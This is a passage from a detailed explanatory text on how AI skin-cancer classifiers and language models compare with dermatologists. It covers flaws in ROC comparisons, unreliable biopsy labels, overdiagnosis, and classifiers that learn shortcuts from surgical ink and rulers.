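Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that this error is widespread in medical AI research, and cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of the publications comparing doctors with AI used such averages. They propose a method from the statistics of diagnostic tests, where researchers combine many studies of one test by fitting a single curve, called a summary ROC curve, through all the studies' points. The same software can fit a curve through the points of many doctors, and the area under that curve can then be compared with the classifier's AUC.

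Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a curve to the results of the 22 dermatologists who judged Esteva's photographs of melanomas and nevi. The area under it was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the classifier. Only four of the 22 did worse than the "average dermatologist" that Esteva and colleagues had plotted. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer found the same gap between average points and fitted curves in data from 301 readers in Tschandl's 2020 study of doctors working with AI advice.

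The reversal in Esteva's test is weaker evidence than it looks, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each dermatologist's position by eye from the published plot. The area under the dermatologists' curve also depends on the shape assumed for it where there are no data points, since no dermatologist flagged almost everything or almost nothing. Esteva's plots still show most dermatologists below the classifier's curve. But the reanalysis does show that the plotted average understated the dermatologists' performance, and that the 2017 test is not firm evidence that the classifier outperformed them.

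### The contests of 2018 to 2020

Haenssle, a dermatologist at the University of Heidelberg, led the first comparison with a large international group of dermatologists. *Man against machine* (2018) compared 58 dermatologists, 30 of them experts, with Inception v4, a successor of the network that Esteva used, on 100 dermoscopic images. The dermatologists judged each case twice, first from the dermoscopic image alone and later with clinical photographs and information about the patient as well.

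With the dermoscopic image alone, the dermatologists averaged a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%. At the same sensitivity, the CNN's specificity was 82.5%. When Haenssle's group instead set the CNN's specificity at the dermatologists' 71.3%, it detected 95% of the melanomas, according to the cancer news site ecancer. The extra information raised the dermatologists' sensitivity to 88.9% and their specificity to 75.7%, but they still did worse than the CNN, which used only the dermoscopic image.

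Some of that lead comes from averaging, because the doctors varied, with standard deviations of 9.3 points in sensitivity and 11.2 in specificity. The comparison of areas in *Man against machine*, 0.86 for the CNN against 0.79 for the dermatologists, has a related flaw. The 0.79 equals the average of the doctors' mean sensitivity (86.6%) and specificity (71.3%), which is the area under two straight lines joining their average point to the corners of the plot, while the CNN's 0.86 is the area under its full curve. Measured from one point in the same way, the CNN would get about 0.85, so this flaw made little difference. The CNN probably did read these images better than most of the dermatologists.

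In *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists* (2019), Brinker's group compared the answers of the 157 German dermatologists with those of its own CNN. Unlike Esteva's network, the CNN was trained only on public images, 12,378 in total. At the dermatologists' average sensitivity of 74.1%, its specificity was 86.5%, compared with their 60%. At their average specificity, it found 87.5% of the melanomas. The three chief physicians did better than the average, with a specificity of 69.2% at a sensitivity of 73.3%, but the CNN found 84.5% of the melanomas at that specificity.

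Individual sensitivities ranged from 40% to 100% and specificities from 21.3% to 91.3%. The readers therefore disagreed widely about how much suspicion justifies a biopsy, and the average point must lie well below the performance of a typical reader. The count of 136 dermatologists is a better guide because it does not depend on the average. Still, the dermatologists as a group performed fairly weakly. Cochrane estimated a sensitivity of 81% at a specificity of 80% for doctors who see only dermoscopic images, far above what these readers achieved. More experienced readers did barely better. By Brinker and colleagues' measure, which for a yes-or-no answer is the same as balanced accuracy, those with more than 12 years of practice scored 0.68 and those with two years or less 0.66. Hard images, an unfamiliar format and a lack of consequences may all have contributed to these results.

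The largest comparison of the period grew out of the 2018 ISIC challenge, in which research groups trained classifiers on HAM10000 and submitted diagnoses for 1,511 new images. *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019) compared 139 algorithms from 77 laboratories with 511 human readers from 63 countries. Just over half of the readers were board-certified dermatologists, and the rest included dermatology residents and general practitioners. Each reader diagnosed random batches of 30 images, choosing among seven categories such as melanoma, nevus and basal cell carcinoma.

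| | Correct diagnoses out of 30 |
|---|---|
| All human readers | 17.91 |
| 27 experts with more than 10 years' experience | 18.78 |
| All 139 algorithms | 19.92 |
| Top three algorithms | 25.43 |

The average algorithm got only two more diagnoses right per batch than the average reader, but the best three algorithms got 6.65 more right than the experts. Choosing the best three of 139 after the test favours the machines a little, because luck as well as quality affects which entries rank highest, but with 1,511 test images luck cannot explain a gap of that size.

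Some of the algorithms' lead also came from testing them on images from the same sources as their training images. The experts trailed the top three algorithms by 11.4% on those images, but by 3.6% on images from other sources. (These percentages come from a separate calculation, since a deficit of 6.65 in a batch of 30 is 22%.) The smaller lead is more relevant to a clinic buying a classifier, because the clinic will usually have supplied none of the training images.

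The contest's rules also favored the algorithms. Every lesion belonged to one of the seven categories the algorithms had trained on, and ISIC did not add lesions from outside the training categories until its 2019 test. LISAvienna, Vienna's life-science agency, noted in its report of the results that the readers did not know the patient's age. A seborrheic keratosis is unusual in a 20-year-old, so a doctor who knows the age can avoid some mistakes.

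In *Man against machine reloaded* (2020), Haenssle, Fink and colleagues tried to bring the test closer to dermatologists' usual working conditions. They assembled 100 cases that included many kinds of growth besides nevi and melanomas. The classifier was Moleanalyzer Pro, a CNN sold in Europe, whose prototype Haenssle had helped to develop. The 96 dermatologists again judged each case twice, once with and once without a close-up photograph and the patient's age, sex and lesion site. Each time they gave a diagnosis and chose whether to treat or remove the lesion, check it again later, or do nothing.

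| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' diagnosis, dermoscopic image only | 83.8% | 77.6% |
| Dermatologists' decision, dermoscopic image only | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| Dermatologists' diagnosis, full case | 90.6% | 82.4% |
| Dermatologists' decision, full case | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Moleanalyzer Pro at its commercial threshold | 95.0% | 76.7% |

In the first row the CNN has a clear advantage in sensitivity. By the fourth row the advantage is less than one percentage point. The set contained only 40 malignant or precancerous lesions, of which the CNN missed two, so a single lesion accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Haenssle and colleagues also used a separate set of 400 images to set the CNN's threshold to match the dermatologists' specificity, and its sensitivity remained at 95%. On the full cases the dermatologists' decisions were slightly more accurate than the CNN's, at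 85.9% against 84.0%, and dermatologists with over five years of dermoscopy experience reached 88.5%.

The scoring of decisions helped the dermatologists because "check it again later" counted as correct for both benign lesions and actinic keratoses, which are precancerous patches that seldom become invasive. An unsure doctor could therefore still be marked correct. That seems reasonable, because follow-up is a real option in a clinic, and doctors lose that option in a study where they must choose between biopsy and reassurance.

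A Korean study suggests that even a reader study generous to doctors may understate their accuracy. In *Assessment of deep neural networks* (2020), 44 dermatologists each judged images of 30 cases, and the algorithm was about as good as they were at separating malignant from benign lesions. The researchers also compared the algorithm with the diagnoses doctors had recorded when they saw patients in person. Over 10,315 cases, the treating doctors' first diagnosis was correct 65.4% of the time and the algorithm's 42.6%, averaged across 32 kinds of lesion. With three guesses allowed, the figures were 74.7% and 61.9%. Part of the difference between the two comparisons arises because naming one of 32 diseases is harder than spotting cancer, but the treating doctors could also examine the patient, while the algorithm had only the pictures.

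### PanDerm and 652 physicians

The CNNs in these contests learned from images that dermatologists or pathologists had to label. PanDerm, the foundation model mentioned earlier, gets most of its training without labels. Yan, Yu, Primiero and colleagues describe it in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025). They pretrained it on more than two million skin images from 11 institutions, including close-up photographs, dermoscopic images, whole-body photographs and microscope slides. During pretraining, the training program hides parts of an image and adjusts the network until it can predict the features of the missing parts from the rest. Adapting PanDerm to a diagnostic task then takes far fewer labelled images.

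*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of PanDerm and a first-generation CNN with 652 physicians. Yan was also the lead author of the paper that introduced PanDerm, so the team had no obvious reason to set the model up badly. The test had 1,117 cases, each with at least one ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image, and the patient's details and history. The researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumours and kept the uneven image quality of routine practice. Each physician diagnosed 100 cases drawn at random in fixed proportions, choosing among nine categories.

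| | Accuracy across nine categories |
|---|---|
| Experts with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than one year's experience | 59.1% |
| First-generation CNN | 56.7% |

The first-generation CNN performed worse than even the least experienced physicians. Similar CNNs had outperformed most dermatologists in 2018 and 2019, but those tests used narrower sets of lesions, and the dermatologists often saw only one image of each lesion. PanDerm matched physicians with three to ten years of experience.

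But PanDerm performed best at the simpler task of telling benign from malignant lesions, according to LaGrego (2026) in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The version that used only dermoscopic images had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians. Its AUC was 0.91, against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus, and its specificity was 94%, against 65%.

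Part of the explanation is that the comparisons involve different people. The 74.2% is for the experts, and the 0.65 is for all 652 physicians, including beginners. PanDerm beat the whole group on both measures. Only the experts' ranking depends on the measure, because the two measures count different mistakes. Accuracy across nine categories counts every wrong diagnosis equally. The benign-or-malignant measure ignores a wrong diagnosis that still puts the lesion in the correct group, such as calling a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma. It gives equal weight to the share of cancers missed and the share of benign lesions called malignant.

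The following results are invented, but they resemble the pattern in the study. An expert and a program each diagnose 100 lesions, of which 40 are malignant and 60 are benign.

| | Expert | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Exact diagnosis correct | 74 | 72 |
| Wrong name, correct side of the line | 2 | 12 |
| Cancer called benign | 4 | 12 |
| Benign lesion called cancer | 20 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 70.0% |
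| Specificity | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.3% | 81.7% |

The expert classifies more lesions correctly than the program but has lower balanced accuracy, because most of the expert's errors are false alarms. Many patients would choose the expert because the program misses three times as many cancers.

PanDerm's balanced accuracy of 0.82 and specificity of 94% imply that it flagged about 70% of the malignant lesions. The same calculation gives about 65% for the physicians. However, Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) states that physicians in general were more sensitive than the AI. The published accounts agree that the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity. PanDerm's sensitivity depends on the chosen threshold as well as the model.

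Adding photographs and patient data cut PanDerm's accuracy across the nine categories from 72.2% to 66.3%, whereas physicians generally benefit from such context, as they did in both of Haenssle's studies. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that Anriot and colleagues suspect the photographs caused the drop. The model had trained on close-ups, and many of the test photographs showed the lesion from further away against a more complicated background. Both versions of PanDerm also seemed to miss a disproportionate number of cancers on the palms and soles, which are probably scarce in public training images.

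Despite its title, the study had physicians work from stored cases rather than in a clinic. The researchers chose more difficult lesions than an ordinary practice sees, and most of the readers were French. The study does show convincingly that broader cases and fuller information remove the large lead classifiers had over experienced dermatologists in the 2019 contest, even when the classifier is far better than those of 2019.

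### General-purpose models on skin images

Many people now have access to large language models that will diagnose a photograph despite having no training in dermatology. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, October 2026), a test by a dermatologist, compared two of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with Inception v3, the network Esteva had used nine years earlier.

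Lynch took 200 biopsied lesions from MILK10k, a public dataset that pairs a close-up photograph of each lesion with a dermoscopic image, choosing a set number at random for each diagnosis. Lynch gave the language models only these two images of each lesion and asked for the most likely of six diagnoses, with "unsure" as an option, and whether the patient could safely go home without treatment, biopsy or follow-up. Lynch also retrained Inception v3 much as Esteva had, training it for about 20 minutes on 68,011 images from the ISIC Archive after removing every picture of the test lesions and of the patients who had them.

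| Diagnosis (number of lesions) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (30) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Nevus (50) | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrheic keratosis (50) | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All (200) | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The CNN named 62% of the lesions correctly and each language model 42%, a gap too wide to be chance. The difference on melanoma is less certain because there were only 30 melanomas, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 27% to 61% for the CNN and 14% to 44% for GPT-6 Astra. None of the three did well on the melanomas. The lesions were hard to classify, since doctors had biopsied all of them, including the harmless ones.

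The models differed in the kind of mistakes they made as well as the number. GPT-6 Astra labelled 75 lesions basal cell carcinoma, three times the true number, and 14 of them were melanomas. That diagnosis is wrong but would still send the patient for treatment. The CNN gave 14 of the 30 melanomas a harmless label, nevus or seborrheic keratosis, which would be more dangerous if a clinic relied on the top label alone. A clinic could instead add up the CNN's scores for the cancers and set a threshold on the total, as Esteva and colleagues did with their 757 classes. Both language models also made this more dangerous kind of mistake on an early invasive melanoma on an ear, calling it a seborrheic keratosis and advising that the patient could go home, while the CNN identified it.

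The CNN had some advantages in this test. It was trained on 68,011 images from the archive that also distributes MILK10k, so it had seen many similar images, and it had learned to choose among the relevant diseases. The language models received one standard prompt and no examples. This resembles how a patient or busy doctor would use them, but it is a poor measure of how well they could do after training on the same images.

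Language models also make it harder to draw an ROC curve, because they answer in words and do not automatically supply a score for each lesion. A researcher can ask for a confidence estimate, as Lynch did. But *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), which tests three commercial models on photographs that patients took themselves, cites earlier research that found such estimates become less reliable on unfamiliar material. In one of Lynch's cases, GPT-6 Astra diagnosed an invasive melanoma with very little pigment as a basal cell carcinoma and reported 95% confidence. A researcher who set a threshold on reported confidence would have treated this wrong diagnosis as one of the model's most reliable.

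## How reliable the biopsy diagnosis is as the correct answer

Every accuracy figure quoted so far depends on someone's diagnosis of each lesion. For suspected melanomas, a pathologist nearly always makes that diagnosis, and pathologists disagree more often than the term "biopsy-proven" suggests.

### Where the labels come from

When a doctor removes a lesion, the pathologist's diagnosis becomes its label. Researchers label a lesion left on the skin as benign if it does not change during follow-up or if several experts agree that it is harmless. In all 11 prospective studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed, histopathology was the reference standard for suspected melanomas. Five of the studies also used it for every benign lesion, because doctors had removed them all. The other six required it only for suspicious lesions, and some of those studies used follow-up or doctors' judgement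 for the rest.

Follow-up and expert consensus are both less reliable than a biopsy. A slow-growing melanoma may look the same after a few months. If the experts all overlook a melanoma that the classifier flags, the researchers will record the classifier's correct answer as a false alarm.

Many researchers avoid these problems by testing only on removed lesions, as Esteva and colleagues did. This leads to verification bias, a distortion that occurs when a lesion's chance of getting a firm diagnosis depends on how suspicious it looked. Suppose patients at a clinic have 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas. The doctors remove 100 lesions, including 18 of the melanomas, and miss the other two melanomas. A classifier flags 17 of the 18 removed melanomas and one of the two that the doctors missed. It clears 50 of the 82 harmless lesions that the doctors removed and 880 of the 898 that they left.

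| | Removed lesions only | All 1,000 lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' sensitivity | 100% (18 of 18) | 90% (18 of 20) |
| Doctors' specificity | 0% (0 of 82) | 91.6% (898 of 980) |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 94.4% (17 of 18) | 90% (18 of 20) |
| Classifier's specificity | 61.0% (50 of 82) | 94.9% (930 of 980) |

A researcher who has only the removed lesions has only the first column of figures. The doctors' results in that column are meaningless because it includes only lesions they had decided to remove. Leaving out the easy moles makes the classifier's specificity look much worse than it would be in the clinic, and leaving out the unsuspected melanomas makes its sensitivity look a little better. No clinic could remove 900 apparently harmless lesions to find two melanomas, so researchers can reduce this bias but seldom eliminate it.

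### How often pathologists disagree

A pathologist's diagnosis is still a judgement about what cells look like. *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) is the largest study of how consistent that judgement is. The researchers recruited 187 pathologists from 10 US states and gave each of them 48 cases from a collection of 240 skin biopsies, so that between 36 and 39 pathologists examined the same glass slide for each case. The pathologists used an average of 10 different diagnostic terms per case, so the researchers grouped the terms into five classes by the treatment each would call for. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists diagnosed the same slides again without being told that they had seen them before. The researchers also compared the first round of answers with the consensus of three experienced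 specialists.

| Class | Same pathologist, second time | Another pathologist | Specialists' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly atypical nevus | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II: moderately atypical nevus | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: severely atypical nevus or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |

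The first two columns of percentages group the cases by the pathologist's first diagnosis, and the last column groups them by the specialists' diagnosis. Agreement was fairly good for plainly harmless moles and thicker melanomas, but poor for everything in between. When pathologists saw a lesion again after calling it a moderately atypical nevus, they gave it the same class only about a third of the time.

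Some of this disagreement would not affect a classifier that only has to separate melanomas from nevi. A pathologist who moves a lesion from class I to class II has called it a nevus both times. Larger disagreements were less common. When the specialists put a case in class I or II, the study pathologists called it an invasive melanoma in 1.8% of readings. When the specialists diagnosed a thin invasive melanoma, the pathologists put it in class I or II in 15% of readings. Class III is a problem for a classifier's developers because it combines severely atypical nevi with melanoma in situ (melanoma still confined to the epidermis), which the classifier has to tell apart.

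The test also contained a much higher share of difficult cases than a pathologist normally sees, since about 83% of biopsies of melanocytic lesions belong to class I. After adjusting for this, Elmore and colleagues estimated that a panel of three specialists would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses in ordinary practice, lower the class of 8.0% and raise the class of 9.2%. They also estimated that the panel would move 16% of patients diagnosed with invasive melanoma down to class I or II, but only 0.5% of patients in those two classes up to invasive melanoma. Among biopsies, lesions in the two lowest classes outnumber invasive melanomas by more than 20 to one, so even if pathologists rarely mistake them for melanoma, these errors make up a sizeable share of melanoma diagnoses.

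The pathologists had one slide per case and could not order special stains or ask a colleague, so hospital diagnoses are probably somewhat more reliable than these figures suggest. A newer study, *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), used diagnoses from routine care. It covered 792 lesions that doctors at eight German university hospitals had removed because they might be melanoma. Eight outside experts, with a median of 34 years' experience, classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ, nevus or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. All eight agreed on only 10 of the 73 lesions finally labelled melanoma in situ. The experts reached no majority on a third of the invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick, but nearly always reached one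 on thicker tumours.

The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital pathologist's for 118 lesions, or 14.9%. At least 56 of these changes, affecting 7% of all lesions, were between melanoma and another diagnosis. The panel changed 41 lesions from melanoma to something else and at least 15 the other way. A program that matched the panel on every lesion would appear to miss 41 of roughly 298 melanomas if researchers scored it against the hospitals' labels, giving it a measured sensitivity of about 86%. Many of the differences between classifiers and dermatologists in reader studies are smaller than that 14-point loss.

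Pathologists disagree even more about lesions that doctors send for a second opinion. Alexander, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability in histopathologic diagnosis*, compared outside pathologists' diagnoses of 1,491 lesions with the reviewing centre's and found that 33% differed. Among lesions whose first pathologist was unsure of the risk but recommended a particular treatment, the reviewers changed 79.2% of the diagnoses, most of them to benign.

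### Melanomas that would never have caused harm

Even if pathologists always agreed, their diagnosis would describe how the cells look, not whether the lesion would have harmed the patient. Some lesions meet the microscopic definition of cancer but would never cause symptoms or death, and finding one is called overdiagnosis. In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, Adamson and Welch (2019) argue that a classifier trained on pathologists' labels will label these lesions as cancer too. Because it works quickly and cheaply, it may encourage doctors to examine more tissue from more patients. Health Imaging quotes them as saying, "Higher throughput—more tissue, more patients—will only increase opportunities for overdiagnosis."

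Adamson and Welch were mainly concerned with programs that read pathology slides, but their argument also applies to programs that read pictures of skin. Those programs learn from the same pathologists' labels, and their advice can directly affect which moles a doctor removes.

The evidence that overdiagnosis is common comes mostly from population statistics. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Denmark, the rate of melanoma in situ rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019, while deaths from melanoma stayed level. The National Cancer Institute points out that deaths should have fallen if doctors had been finding many more life-threatening cancers in time to cure them. Dangerous melanomas may have become more common while earlier removal kept deaths level, but Elder (2024), in *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, considers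 this unlikely because doctors would have had to catch nearly all the additional dangerous tumours.

Pathologists' criteria have changed as well. Elder describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read slides from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally classified as atypical nevi. The HAM10000 images come from a 20-year period, so some of their labels may reflect an older definition of melanoma than others.

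Estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely. *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA* (Adamson, Shen, Welch and colleagues, 2024) put it at 49.7% of melanomas in white men and 64.6% in white women in 2018, and above 85% for melanoma in situ in both. A review of 28 studies, cited in *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands*, gave a range of 29% to 60%. The estimates differ partly because researchers have few unscreened populations to compare with and know little about how early melanomas develop if left alone. Desai, a dermatologist, told Dermatology Times that the American figures did not match what happens in practice. But clinical experience cannot settle the question, because a doctor who removes a melanoma never learns how it would have developed.

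The problem's existence is more certain than whether AI makes it worse. Greco and colleagues found little direct evidence linking new diagnostic technology to population-wide rates of melanoma in situ. In a trial of an AI skin app, reported in MDedge's *AI skin cancer apps*, app users had no more melanoma diagnoses than the control group, but more of them saw a doctor about benign lesions.

### Panels, a middle category and survival

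Using several pathologists per lesion would make labels more consistent. At one of the eight German hospitals, the expert panel disagreed with the local diagnosis in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the five others that supplied enough lesions for a comparison. That hospital requires two pathologists to agree on every melanoma, routinely stains suspicious samples to identify melanocytes, and often examines ambiguous lesions by confocal microscopy before surgery. Haggenmüller and colleagues think these practices may explain the difference, though data from one hospital are not enough to determine which of them matters.

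The make-up of a panel also affects which borderline lesions it calls melanoma. Elder and Greco et al. both cite research in which skin pathologists were more likely than general pathologists to call a borderline lesion a thin melanoma. A panel of specialists might therefore increase overdiagnosis, although the German experts changed far more melanomas to other diagnoses than other diagnoses to melanoma.

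Adamson and Welch propose training classifiers on three categories instead of two. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* describes these as lesions that a diverse panel unanimously calls cancer, lesions that it unanimously calls harmless, and lesions on which it disagrees. The last group would get a closer look from the pathologist and perhaps gentler treatment. This would be more honest than labelling every lesion either cancer or harmless, but the middle group could be very large. The eight German experts, choosing among four diagnoses, disagreed on 46.5% of the lesions. That share would be smaller if they had only to say whether each lesion was cancer, and it would also depend on the size of the panel.

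Pathologists have a similar option in their own classification. The 2023 version of the system that Elmore and colleagues used puts melanoma in situ and severely atypical nevi in one class and recommends removing more skin around the lesion for both. A dataset labelled this way would not depend on the distinction that pathologists find hardest. But the system remains optional and few pathologists use it, according to *Pre and post-analytical guidelines for the microscopic diagnosis of melanoma*, the Brazilian Society of Pathology's recommendations.

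The most direct answer to Adamson and Welch would be to base labels on what happened to patients. Elder describes almost 1,000 patients under 44 with thin melanomas that had barely entered the dermis, none of whom died of melanoma within seven years. Elder suggests provisionally calling a very low-risk lesion a "melanocytic neoplasm of low malignant potential" instead of a melanoma. But doctors had removed these patients' tumours, so their survival shows only that the cancer had not spread fatally before surgery. It cannot show that the cancer would have stayed harmless if left untreated. Laboratory tests on the tumour cells do not yet solve this problem, because researchers have mostly checked them against experts' diagnoses rather than deaths.

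### Images that both networks and experts get wrong

Some errors may come from the image itself. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five CNNs on the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC contest, using cross-validation so that each type of network was tested on every image. All five networks misclassified the same 823 images (3.2%). If errors fell on images at random, we would expect between zero and three such images.

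That result may reflect weaknesses the networks shared, since they had similar designs and learned from the same pictures, rather than unusually hard images. Cino and colleagues therefore asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 of the difficult images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly. The dermatologists saw the patient's details and chose among the contest's eight diagnoses, and could also mark a case as uncertain.

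| | Images all networks got wrong | Images all networks got right |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' accuracy | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Agreement with the label (kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 53% | 90% |
| Specificity for melanoma | 65% | 87.5% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. On the difficult images, the dermatologists agreed with the labels barely more often than they would by chance. The contrast with the comparison images is somewhat exaggerated because those were images that were easy for every network, not a random sample.

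The majority of the dermatologists recognised 31 of 58 melanomas that all five networks missed. They also wrongly diagnosed melanoma in 33 of the 94 other difficult lesions, so a readiness to suspect melanoma may explain much of their success.

The dermatologists judged 18 of the 270 images too blurred or poor to diagnose, and such images were more common in the difficult group. Taking another picture could solve that problem, but it would not help with lesions whose labels are wrong. The study cannot easily separate mislabelled lesions from ambiguous ones, because networks and experts would disagree with the label in both cases. Cino and colleagues think mislabelling is an unlikely explanation because histopathology had confirmed 245 of the 254 difficult images whose labels they could trace. But the German panel changed about one hospital diagnosis in seven, and wrong labels should be more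 common among images whose labels five networks all contradicted than in the dataset as a whole.

The traced images, all from HAM10000, also show the effect of verification bias. Histopathology had confirmed 96% of them, compared with 53.3% of HAM10000 as a whole. Doctors had chosen to remove nearly all the lesions that the networks misclassified, and few of them had been labelled by follow-up or expert agreement.

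No dermatologist or classifier can therefore be expected to score perfectly on this kind of test. All five networks missed 3.2% of the images, but the highest achievable score could be above or below 96.8%, since a better network might get some of those images right, and the five may have guessed correctly on others that are just as ambiguous. The limit also depends on the lesions. It should be close to 100% for obvious moles and thick melanomas and much lower for melanoma in situ, on which pathologists often disagree even when examining the tissue. A classifier that scored almost perfectly on lesions like these would be suspect, because it would have to match the original pathologist's opinion where other pathologists would have given a different one. It might do so by detecting which clinic supplied each image and learning how that clinic's pathologists tend to diagnose.

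## Ink, rulers and borders: when a classifier relies on the wrong part of the image

Photographs taken in clinics can show surgical ink on the skin, a ruler beside the lesion, or a scale that the camera prints along one edge. Public collections of dermoscopic images also contain hairs, gel bubbles and dark corners left by the round lens. If one of these features appears more often with melanomas than with nevi in the training images, a network can learn it as a sign of cancer. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

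### How ink becomes a sign of cancer

A doctor who is worried about a lesion may outline it in ink so that the surgeon removes the right one, or photograph it next to a ruler to record its size. Doctors seldom do this for harmless moles, so ink and rulers appear more often in pictures of cancers. Training adjusts the network towards anything that reduces its errors, and the labels don't distinguish a pen mark from a feature of the tumour. The network can therefore learn to treat ink or a ruler as a sign of cancer.

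The following training set is invented. Doctors have inked 30% of the melanomas and 2% of the nevi.

| | Melanomas | Nevi | Share that are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ink | 300 | 180 | 62.5% |
| Without ink | 700 | 8,820 | 7.4% |

Ink is 15 times as common on melanomas as on nevi, so a network that has learned this pattern multiplies the odds of melanoma by 15 when it detects ink. If a mole's appearance alone gives a 10% chance of melanoma, or odds of 1 to 9, ink beside it raises the odds to 15 to 9 and the score to 0.625. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the network will flag any inked lesion that would have scored at least 0.0625 without the ink.

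The absence of ink changes the score much less, because most melanomas in this set have no ink either. It multiplies the odds by 0.71, which lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.42. The shortcut therefore causes mostly false alarms. It would be more dangerous if doctors had inked 90% of the melanomas, because the network would then flag an unmarked lesion only if it otherwise looked about 91% likely to be melanoma. The network would miss many melanomas that no doctor had yet suspected.

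An ordinary test does not expose the problem, because its images come from the same archive as the training images and contain the same pattern. The shortcut therefore raises the classifier's score. The harm appears when the classifier is used in a clinic with different practices, such as one where nurses mark every lesion before photographing it.

In a short letter, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), Narla, Kuprel and colleagues from the Stanford group wrote that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler, and that pictures with rulers in their dataset were more often of malignant lesions. Three of the five authors had also worked on the 2017 Esteva classifier. The letter mentions the effect only in passing and does not measure how much a ruler changed the score. Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate by saying that the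 program had become a ruler detector. A program that detected only rulers could hardly have reached an AUC of 0.91 on three sets of biopsied lesions unless rulers appeared beside nearly all the cancers and almost none of the other lesions.

### The same moles with and without ink

Winkler's group at Heidelberg, which included Haenssle, measured the effect of ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 lesions through a dermoscope with and without surgical pen marks, then made a third set by cropping the pictures to the lesion to remove the ink. The classifier was a CNN trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device in Europe.

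| | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Nevi flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink beside the lesion | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Each mole was tested with and without ink, so the difficulty of the lesions cannot explain the change. The researchers suggested that the melanoma images used for training had contained a lot of ink, but they did not test this.

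The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Ink raised the scores of both nevi (harmless moles) and melanomas, so most melanomas still ranked above most nevi, but many nevi now scored above the threshold. Judged by AUC alone, the classifier would have looked only slightly worse, but a clinic using the fixed threshold would have had 41 more false alarms among the 107 nevi.

Cropping reduced the false alarms to three, fewer than the 17 on the clean, uncropped pictures. Something in the surrounding skin may have been raising the scores of harmless moles even without ink. Cropping also makes the lesion fill more of the frame, which gives the network more detail, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

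The group then studied scale bars, the small printed rulers that many dermoscopic cameras add to a picture. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested Moleanalyzer Pro, the commercial classifier from Haenssle's 2020 reader study. The researchers digitally added different manufacturers' scale bars to pictures of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, making six sets with bars to compare with the set without. Nothing else in the pictures changed, so any difference in the scores must come from the bars.

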